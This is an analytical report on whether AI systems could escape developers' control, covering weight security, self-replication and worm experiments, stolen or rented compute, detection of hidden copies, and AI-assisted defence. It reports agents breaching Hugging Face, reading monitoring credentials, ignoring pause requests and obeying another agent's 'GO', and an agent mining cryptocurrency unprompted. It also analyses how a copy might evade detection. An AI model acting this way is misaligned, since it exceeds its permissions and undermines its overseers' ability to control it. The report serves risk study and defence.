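Anthropic's 2025 protections under its AI Safety Level 3 standard include more than 100 new security controls. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes sophisticated insiders and targeted attacks by states, and its list of attackers doesn't include AI systems. Anthropic also called its traffic limits "preliminary" and expected that it would take time for them to make undetected theft very difficult.

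The news site SOFX reports that by 2026 Anthropic had listed eight routes to catastrophic sabotage by its own models, including a model copying itself to outside servers and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. The list comes from the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. In August, after the summer's cyber incidents, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

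Anthropic's current policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, including the chief executive. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy names RAND's Level 4. This is a recommendation and does not mean that Anthropic has reached that level. In autumn 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its roadmap because it is building more of its own.

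OpenAI has published less about its weights. On 7 August it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one program or shared service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet, as breaking into Artifactory did. As of 18 August, it had only started to introduce the new requirements. Its August and September announcements don't specify which attackers the weight protections should be able to stop.

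Outside checks cover only parts of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications, some of which required audits, but these assess general security practices, not whether the company's model could steal its own weights. Anthropic also hires outside specialists to attack its systems, and says that auditors suggested important improvements to the early design of its 2025 protections. In the most relevant public test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

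In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher says that the companies' actual security levels aren't public and that some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops. From Level 2 upwards, RAND rules out storing weights on laptops, because a thief needs only the least protected copy.

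## Taking over computers and running copies on them

An AI that leaves its developer's machines needs other computers to run on, and most don't have enough memory for a large model.

### How much memory a copy needs

The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the number of bits in each, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 54 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the smallest number of these GPUs that can hold the weights of this model and of larger ones, including the trillion-weight example from earlier.

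| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB, 1 GPU | 27 GB, 1 GPU | 13.5 GB, 1 GPU |
| 122 billion | 244 GB, 4 GPUs | 122 GB, 2 GPUs | 61 GB, 1 GPU |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB, 25 GPUs | 1,000 GB, 13 GPUs | 500 GB, 7 GPUs |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need memory for data about the text the model is processing, and each simultaneous task needs its own share. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a model that fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, which could handle about three requests at once. A 96-gigabyte GPU could handle about six.

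For a large model, the GPUs also have to be close together. Each token requires a pass through the whole model, so machines that each hold part of the weights have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Data centres have very fast links for this, but homes don't. A trillion-weight model spread over dozens of gaming computers would be slow, and it would stop whenever one of the owners switched off their computer.

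Suitable GPUs exist in large numbers. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, based on $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and the revenue includes networking equipment, so their estimate may be somewhat high. It also doesn't show how many of these GPUs an intruder could reach. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They think the main obstacle to this kind of spread is probably finding servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

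A smaller model could run on many more machines. Models with up to about 40 billion weights can run on the best consumer GPUs if the weights are compressed, which would make gaming computers possible targets. But compression can't make a large model that small. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 makes the file four times smaller, whereas going from a trillion weights to 27 billion means running a different model. The large model could train a small one to imitate it (distillation), but it would need compute for the training. Otherwise it would have to give its goal to an existing open-weight model.

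The smaller model would also be less capable. Guan and colleagues found that models that fit on one GPU lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attacks, write faulty code and have less knowledge of specialised security techniques. The researchers made up for much of this with an elaborate control program that split the work into stages and gave the model relevant information at each one.

### Copying with access supplied

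Researchers disagree about what counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues count one only if the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them all end up on another machine. In other tests, copying the control program alone counts, even if the model runs elsewhere, and so does installing a different model. These differences matter because only a complete copy can keep running after the original stops.

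Until 2025, developers mostly tested self-replication in pieces. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their models subtasks such as starting a cloud server or installing a small open-weight model, and concluded that the models could complete only a few of them. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole process. They built agents on 32 models and instructed each agent to start a running copy of itself. An attempt counted as a success if the copied model and its control program were both running at the end and responded to requests.

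Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded seven times, though with so few attempts their true success rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to do better, but one with only 14 billion weights succeeded three times. The agents had to work out the procedure themselves, including noticing that some necessary software was missing from the installation list, which Pan and colleagues had deliberately left incomplete.

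However, the agents didn't have to break in, because Pan and colleagues gave them the login details. The target was a container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer) on the same physical server, with an 80-gigabyte GPU ready for the copy. So the experiment shows that open-weight models released in 2024 could install themselves on a suitable machine they already had permission to use, but not that they could find or take over such a machine.

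RepliBench, which Sidney Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy there, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model can score well on tasks it usually fails. For example, a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

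The AI Security Institute later reported that on 11 of the task groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled more with installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

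### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the first test that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. Each run used two containers on a GPU server, one holding the agent and the other holding a web application with a deliberate flaw. The agent received a single instruction to break in, obtain login details, and install a working copy of a model and its control program. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

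The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models couldn't copy theirs, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows how often each model refused the task and how often it produced a working copy.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
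|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what a model could do if it were willing. An AI system that had decided to copy itself wouldn't refuse its own plan, and a criminal can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. Qwen's refusals were also inconsistent, and often disappeared when the instructions described the same task as a hacking competition or a safety test. But the rates over all runs are a better guide to what an ordinary user would have got from the unmodified models.

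Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of the runs that they didn't refuse, from which Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4. But the equal scores don't show that the two models are equally skilled, because their tasks differed. GPT-5.4 had to install about 119 gigabytes of another model's weights by itself, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, much smaller weights and could hand the copying to a second agent.

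Installing the copy was harder than breaking in for some models. Claude Opus 4 gained administrator control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. So almost all of the improvement was in ordinary technical work such as moving files, installing software and getting a model to start. This fits the AI Security Institute's finding that earlier models struggled most with the later steps. Qwen3.6-27B had trouble with both parts, failing to gain control in 20 of its 48 runs and failing at a later step in another 12.

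In some runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, which nobody had suggested. Opus 4.6 did this most often. An agent handing its goal to an open-weight model could also download the weights.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines with GPUs in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. Each machine after the first had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

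A single completed chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would work. If Qwen3.6-27B kept its 33% success rate at every step, it would complete three steps in a row about once in 27 tries. In the container tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, which multiply to about one in a thousand. However, an agent on an unmonitored machine can try again after a failure.

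The targets were also much easier than a real company's servers. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The applications stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. The researchers named the target in advance and had already made sure that it had a suitable GPU, so the agents never had to find such a machine, which Air and colleagues regard as the likely bottleneck. But the models they tested are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody had trained or adapted them for this task.

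Two developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules as AI models' measured ability to do it has risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the capabilities that required AI Safety Level 3 protections, but the 2026 version removed it from that list. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

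### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop one by fixing the flaws it uses. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published an experimental worm that uses an open-weight model to study each machine and work out an attack. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, workstations and small connected devices.

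The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 computers and copied itself to 20.4. In the longest chains, copies made further copies for seven generations.

The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure comes from dividing the 23.1 exploited computers by the 31.3 flaws that the worm found. As a share of all 33 computers, it is 70.0%. The paper's other headline figure, that the worm copied itself to 61.8% of the network, does use the 33 computers. The error is small, but it means the two published percentages aren't directly comparable.

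Single attempts failed more often than these averages suggest. The worm found the right flaw in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. Other copies then tried the same computers, and some succeeded. If every attempt had a 44% chance of success, three attempts per computer would take over about 82% of the network. The worm took over 70% in a week, so some computers must have been much harder for it than others.

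Patching known flaws still works against such a worm, but owners would have to patch them faster. Three of the computers had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The computers kept logs but had no antivirus software, active firewall or software monitoring for malicious behaviour. Guan and colleagues describe the victim as a passive observer, so nobody responded to the logs. Every computer had at least one planted flaw and could connect directly to all the others, whereas companies often divide their networks to prevent such direct connections. The results therefore show how well the worm could attack and copy itself when nothing opposed it, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They also deliberately left out features that would make the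 worm harder to detect or remove.

The worm took about five days to spread to half the network, because the model had to process hundreds of requests for each target. This slow pace might give defenders some time, but Guan and colleagues expect the spread to get faster as models and processors improve.

The study claims that the worm can sustain itself on stolen compute, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The main experiment didn't fully test this. Five of the 33 computers were treated as having GPUs, but those five had no physical GPUs in these runs. Every copy of the worm instead sent its requests to 30 GPUs outside the simulated network, which all 15 experiments shared, so no copy had to get a model running on a computer it had taken over.

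In a separate test on real GPUs, Guan and colleagues gave the agent administrator access to a target and had it install the model, start it and launch a copy of the worm that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying only the control program worked in 30 of 32. Each part of the worm therefore works reasonably well, but the study doesn't show the worm running for a week on compute it stole during that time.

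Most of the 20.4 copies would also fail Liu and colleagues' stricter definition, because they were control programs that depended on a model elsewhere. At most five computers in the network could have held the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because requests can move from one GPU machine to another. That is true when the worm has several GPU machines, but a company with only a few could stop most of the copies from acting by disconnecting those machines. Such a worm also needs little compute, since the 15 experiments shared 30 GPUs, an average of two for each network.

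Human engineering also explains part of the result. Early versions of the agent kept making errors installing themselves, so the researchers built tools that handled most of the installation. They also wrote the stages, the memory system and the library of security advice that the model relied on. A criminal group could build something similar and release it deliberately. An AI system acting alone would have to build these parts itself or do without them. A frontier model could probably do much of this work, but it would be much harder for a model that runs on a single GPU, like the one that ran the worm.

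### What criminals do with stolen compute

Criminals have been stealing compute for years, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Miners do large amounts of calculation in return for newly issued coins, and when they use someone else's computer, the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. Guan and colleagues modelled some of their simulated flaws on ones that real mining campaigns used. The TeamTNT campaign got in through management services that owners had left open to the internet, and the Kinsing campaign exploited a serious software flaw in late 2023.

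Miners also target the platforms where people share AI models. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 43 AI applications containing mining code, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate, a service that runs models for a fee. The maker of the Replicate application presented it as a tool for improving image resolution. Anyone who paid to use it would also have been paying for the mining. The maker had configured the mining for Nvidia A100 GPUs, the kind of processor that a copied language model would need.

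Outsiders can run unauthorised work on other people's processors, including expensive ones. But mining cryptocurrency on stolen compute is much easier than running a large model on it. A miner can divide the work into small independent pieces and run them on almost any computer, and if one machine is lost, the miner loses only that machine's share of the income. A large language model needs a lot of memory in one place, and if its weights are spread over thirteen GPUs, losing one stops the whole copy. The success of miners is therefore better evidence that an AI could run small models on single stolen GPUs than that it could run frontier models on stolen compute.

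There is also one report of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, and their times matched periods in the training logs when the agent was using tools and running code.

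The researchers found that the agent had used some of the GPUs intended for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another case, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have allowed someone to control the machine remotely. Neither action was part of the agent's instructions or necessary for its tasks.

This is the closest known case to an AI system diverting compute on its own initiative, but it lacks several parts of the scenario. ROME's developers had already given it the GPUs, so it didn't have to break in to get them. Its mining reduced the compute available for its own training, and there is no report of it running a copy of itself. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as an "instrumental" side effect of training, but doesn't identify a goal that the coins would have served. The amounts involved and the length of the mining are also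 unknown. The case is good evidence that training can produce unauthorised use of compute, but without those details it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to gather resources for later.

### Renting instead of stealing

An AI system with money could rent GPUs legally. Air and colleagues give prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that larger numbers of H100s cost the same per GPU.

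| What the system runs | GPUs | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | One A100 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 |
| 122 billion weights at 8 bits | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | Eight H100s | $20–32 | $14,400–23,040 |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | Sixteen H100s | $40–64 | $28,800–46,080 |

Breaking in also costs money, because the attacking model uses compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost $168. That would rent an A100 for three and a half to seven days, so an intrusion at that price would save money only if the AI could keep the GPU for longer. The same amount would rent a server with eight H100s for only five to eight hours. Theft therefore saves money sooner for a large model than for a small one, although the owner of such an expensive server also has more reason to monitor it. Easier targets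 would cost less to attack, but each failed attempt would add to the total cost.

To rent compute, the system needs a way to pay and an account that the provider will accept. RepliBench includes simplified tasks in which a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require or buy compute from a cloud provider. Obtaining money and compute were among the models' strongest areas in the AI Security Institute's 2025 results, but the institute cautions that success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success with a real provider. An AI might also avoid the checks by persuading or paying a person to open the account, or by working with someone who wants it to run.

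An AI that rents computers is unlikely to cover the rent by mining cryptocurrency. If a GPU could earn more by mining than its rental price, its owner would have good reason to mine with it instead of renting it out. Mining makes much more sense on stolen processors, because someone else pays for them. To cover its rent, an AI would need to sell something more valuable, such as programming work. A capable small model might earn enough to pay rent of $1 to $2 an hour, but a trillion-weight model would have to earn tens of thousands of dollars a month.

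Renting computers attracts less suspicion than hijacking them, which is a major advantage for an AI system trying to keep running. A cloud provider has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints, whereas the owner of a hijacked server may notice that it has slowed down or that the electricity bill has gone up. But renting requires an account and leaves a payment record, and the provider can cut off access immediately. Every extra copy also adds to the rent, while a worm that runs on stolen machines can spread without any income. So an AI system that needs only one inconspicuous copy and has some income would probably do better to rent. Hacking is more attractive for one that has no money, can't pass the identity checks or needs a very large number of copies.

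An intruder with a stolen cloud account can rent suitable GPUs instead of searching the internet for a vulnerable server that has them. The account's owner has already passed the identity checks and pays the bill. This works until the owner looks at the charges or reaches a spending limit. Running a large model makes the charges grow quickly, since sixteen H100s would add roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day.

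## Staying undetected

A copy of a model running on someone else's hardware uses processors, electricity and network connections. The people who own or supply these can usually see how much is being used, so discovery depends largely on whether the use looks normal. For example, a GPU running at full load at three in the morning is normal in a data centre that serves AI models but would be unusual in an architect's office.

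### What a running copy reveals

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, lists the infrastructure traces such a system would leave: the compute it uses, its traffic to outside services, its bills and its stored copies. The study calls these traces the most promising way to detect the system, for anyone with access to the right data. That access is hard to get because the data is split among organizations that rarely share it. A cloud provider sees the bill and the GPU load, a company's security staff see the logins, and a developer sees the requests to its hosted model.

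| What defenders can see | Where it looks ordinary | Where it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of hundreds of gigabytes | Companies that move model files every day | Offices, and connections that normally carry little outgoing traffic |
| Steady GPU load and power use | Servers that answer requests around the clock | Machines that should be idle |
| New program running a language model | Shared research clusters | Servers with one fixed job |
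| Logins | Automated accounts that connect to many machines | Accounts active at a new hour or for a new purpose |
| Scanning for other machines | Authorised security tests | Almost everywhere else |
| Cloud bills | Accounts with large, changing costs | Accounts with a steady monthly charge |
| Traffic between copies | Clusters whose machines exchange data constantly | Machines with no reason to contact each other |

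Scanning is the hardest of these to mistake for ordinary AI work, and it set off OpenAI's alert on 27 June. A copy that is spreading is much easier to notice than one that stays where it is, because it has to scan for new machines.

Several research groups have studied whether power use alone can reveal what a GPU is doing, mostly so that treaty inspectors could check a data centre without trusting its operator. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of measurements, its method told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. An owner could use a similar method to discover that a server bought for weather simulations is running a language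 model. But the method doesn't show who started the work, so it wouldn't distinguish a hidden copy of a model from an authorised one.

Stolen compute can also have a recognisable signature. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared normal AI work on one GPU with simulated cryptocurrency mining. The simulated mining drew extra power and kept the processor at a high clock speed while the GPU's own counters reported no activity, a combination the researchers do not associate with any legitimate workload. A hidden language model would lack this signature if it did the same kind of computing as the models around it.

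The most accurate detection results are for training, which a hidden copy may never do. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on a GPU's electric current while the GPU was idle or running inference, and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But an unauthorised copy running inference on such a GPU would be doing work that the detector accepts. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a large data centre would need a far lower rate.

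Longer observation makes hidden training easier to detect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre whose operator was trying to hide a training run. The most effective of eight disguises worked in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, even with a stricter limit on false alarms. Some runs evidently stay hard to detect all day, because almost none would escape if each of the day's 288 five-minute periods gave an independent 27% chance of detection. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

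An agent that uses someone else's account with a model provider leaves none of these traces on a GPU owner's meter. *Signals in the Noise* points out that people can currently buy inference under a pseudonym, so the agent may not need a stolen account. The signs of such use are unusual patterns of requests and unexplained costs, which the provider and the account's owner are best placed to see.

### How long human intruders stay hidden

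Security firms measure concealment by dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days across its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The median was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, according to Fixed Intel.

Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%, usually to demand a ransom. A summary of the findings on longform.social shows that the time to discovery differs greatly depending on who reveals the intrusion.

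| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days |
| Discovered by the victim | 9 days |
| Reported by an outsider | 25 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days |

The figures cover only victims who hired Mandiant. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true median could be longer. Ransomware may also explain part of the long decline since 2015, because criminals deliberately reveal themselves when they demand money. An AI system that needs to keep its machines would have no reason to reveal itself.

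In July, Hugging Face took about two and a half days to detect its intruders, less than the typical victim, but the intruders were very conspicuous. OpenAI took 55 days, much longer than the median, although the agents were running on its own servers.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the party most likely to know about it, besides the victim, is the model's developer. In July's Hugging Face breach, the developer found out after the victim did. European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal and never went on the market.

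### Intrusions that last more than a year

The strongest evidence that an AI could stay hidden is that some human hackers already do. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a system at will. Mandiant found that intrusions involving it lasted an average of 393 days before discovery. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, roughly the first 300 days of evidence are gone, and they often can't tell how the intruder got in or what was taken.

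Those intruders lasted so long partly because nobody was monitoring the equipment they used. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes how espionage groups install BRICKSTORM malware on network devices that can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant found a similar gap in monitoring on the systems that run many virtual computers on one machine. Careful companies can have both problems too.

This is much stronger evidence for long-lasting access than for long-lasting use of compute. A spy can copy some documents and then do nothing for a month, and keeping the backdoor in place takes almost no electricity or processing. A language model needs GPUs whenever it is working, and if it stops to avoid attention, it also stops making progress. Kutscher notes that the network devices have very little storage, so the machines where human intruders last longest cannot hold a large model. They could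 still relay commands from a model running elsewhere, and a defender who deletes a hidden copy of the model but misses a backdoor on one of these devices leaves the intruder a way back.

The North Korean cases, in which people take remote jobs under false identities, may be the closer comparison. Their employers give them credentials, so they don't have to break in, and they went unnoticed for a median of four months. An AI system that rented GPUs through an account in someone else's name would have the same advantage, because it would look like a paying customer to the provider. It would lose that advantage if the provider checked the customer's identity more closely or if the payments stopped.

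An AI may also need much less time than a human intruder. The University of Toronto's experimental worm took about five days to reach half its network, well within the nine days a typical victim takes to discover an intrusion. Human criminals are getting faster too. The median time between one group breaking in and handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent, since one may be the only warning before the serious part of the attack.

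### Trying again after a failure

An intruder that fails without being noticed can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and q the chance that defenders detect a failed attempt and stop the whole operation. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- it succeeds, with probability p;
- it fails and defenders stop the operation, with probability (1 − p)q;
- it fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the intruder tries again.

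Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance that success comes before detection is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

As an illustration, suppose each attempt at a step has a 9% chance of succeeding (p), and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected (q), which ends the effort. The AI's chance of completing the step is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0455), or 66%, and it takes seven or eight attempts on average to succeed or get caught. The chance of completing five such independent steps is 0.66⁵, or about 13%. With only one attempt at each step, it would be 0.09⁵, or about six in a million, so nearly all of the danger in this example comes from being able to retry.

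| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that a failure ends the operation (q) | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | 66% | 13% |
| 18% | 5% | 81% | 36% |
| 9% | 2.5% | 80% | 32% |
| 9% | 20% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 13% |

Better detection is very effective against a weak intruder. When p is 9%, raising q from 5% to 20% cuts the chance of completing five steps from 13% to 0.4%. Against a more skilled intruder, defenders need far better detection to get the same protection. If p rises to 50%, q also has to rise to 50% to keep the chance at 13%.

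**Skill** raises p, and it may lower q if a better intruder makes fewer mistakes. The available measurements suggest that more capable attackers aren't always better at evading detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was about twice as successful as GPT-5.6 Sol in long attacks but scored almost the same on evasion.

**Patience** raises p because an intruder with time can wait for an easy target. A human loses very little by waiting, but a copy of the AI on stolen GPUs is exposed for as long as it runs there, so patience helps it less.

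**Shared learning** raises p from one attempt to the next. If p starts at 9% and goes up by three percentage points after each failure, the chance of success at one step rises from 66% to 81%. The OpenAI agents shared their discoveries on their message board. Defenders can share what they learn too, and a company that publishes how it detected an attack raises q for other defenders who read the account.

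q depends on whether staff act on alerts as well as on whether sensors detect the attempts. A company that detects half of all failed attempts but acts on only one alert in ten has a q of 5%, the same as a company that detects one in twenty and acts every time. OpenAI's response to its June alert counts as a failure to act, because staff saw the activity and let the run continue.

The formula leaves out the fact that a successful break-in can set off an alarm. If that happened 20% of the time and ended the operation, the chance of passing all five steps would fall from 13% to about 4%. The formula also leaves out the fact that an intruder looking for any available GPU may lose only one target when a company detects it, and can then move on to another. In that case q is lower than the detection rate, because most detections don't end the operation.

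### Keeping copies running for months

Even if nobody is looking for it, a copy of the model on a hijacked machine is unlikely to last forever. Owners reinstall their software, passwords and access tokens expire, updates break programs the model relies on, and companies replace old hardware.

Suppose each machine has a 2% chance per day of being lost for one of these reasons. Half of the copies would be gone after 34 days, and 84% after 90 days. To maintain 100 copies, the system would have to replace two a day. With the values above, that would take about 22 attempts a day. About 20 of them would fail, and defenders would detect about one of those failures each day. So a system that gained its machines undetected would have to continue taking the same risk to keep them. It could also lose many copies at once if they all depended on one stolen account or one unpatched flaw.

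The evidence suggests that AI agents can work reliably for up to about a day, but there is little evidence about longer periods. GPT-6.2 Astra worked on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for a median of 15 hours and succeeded in every run. The Toronto worm ran for seven days, but nobody was repairing or reinstalling the machines. In the institute's 2025 self-replication tests, keeping access to a machine was among the hardest tasks for models. Small daily risks add up over months. A system with a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake each day has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year, while one with a 99.9% chance has a 69% chance.

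Having many copies helps an AI because one can repair or replace another, but the copies have to coordinate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes failures of coordination between agents. One agent complained that another group's programs on Hugging Face's servers were blocking its work, and added, "They ignored our pause requests." Agents also took instructions from other agents without checking them. One had stopped because it doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

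Because the copies trust messages so readily, a defender who found the channel might be able to disrupt the group by sending false ones. Some of the later agents signed their messages, which would make this harder, but signing would also give the copies one more thing to maintain.

Coordination also leaves evidence. According to OpenAI, the unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved a note for its own use and others found it. Written notes would help a group of copies on unreliable machines survive the loss of any one copy. But the files the agents stored also helped OpenAI link the agents to the attack.

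All of this makes a large network of copies much harder to sustain than one or two inconspicuous copies. A single copy on a rented server needs no replacements or coordination, and its software breaks no more often than anyone else's. But it is also easy to lose, because the provider can shut it down with a single decision.

### Using AI to detect AI

Defenders can use AI to keep up with an intruder that acts every few seconds. A language model alerted Hugging Face to the July intrusion. The company then had AI agents read the log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

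Hugging Face couldn't use leading commercial models for this work because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. To analyse an attack, a model has to read the attack commands and the malicious code, and the providers blocked requests that contained them. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. It adds that it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. But in this case they slowed the investigation of agents that were running without the usual safeguards.

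A developer that runs a model itself can also read the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI had AI monitors reading this reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires these monitors in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires them for all use with tools.

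OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in deserves some caution, because the company used its investigation to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A detector will usually do well on the incident its makers studied but may do worse on a new one. These monitors also depend on the developer running the model. Once a copy is on somebody else's hardware, the developer can no longer read its reasoning, and the hardware's owner could do so only after finding the copy.

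Attackers can target the monitoring systems themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during their activity inside OpenAI, the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Axios doesn't report that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to a separate, central store, so that someone who takes over a machine can't remove the evidence already collected. It also recommends raising an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs.

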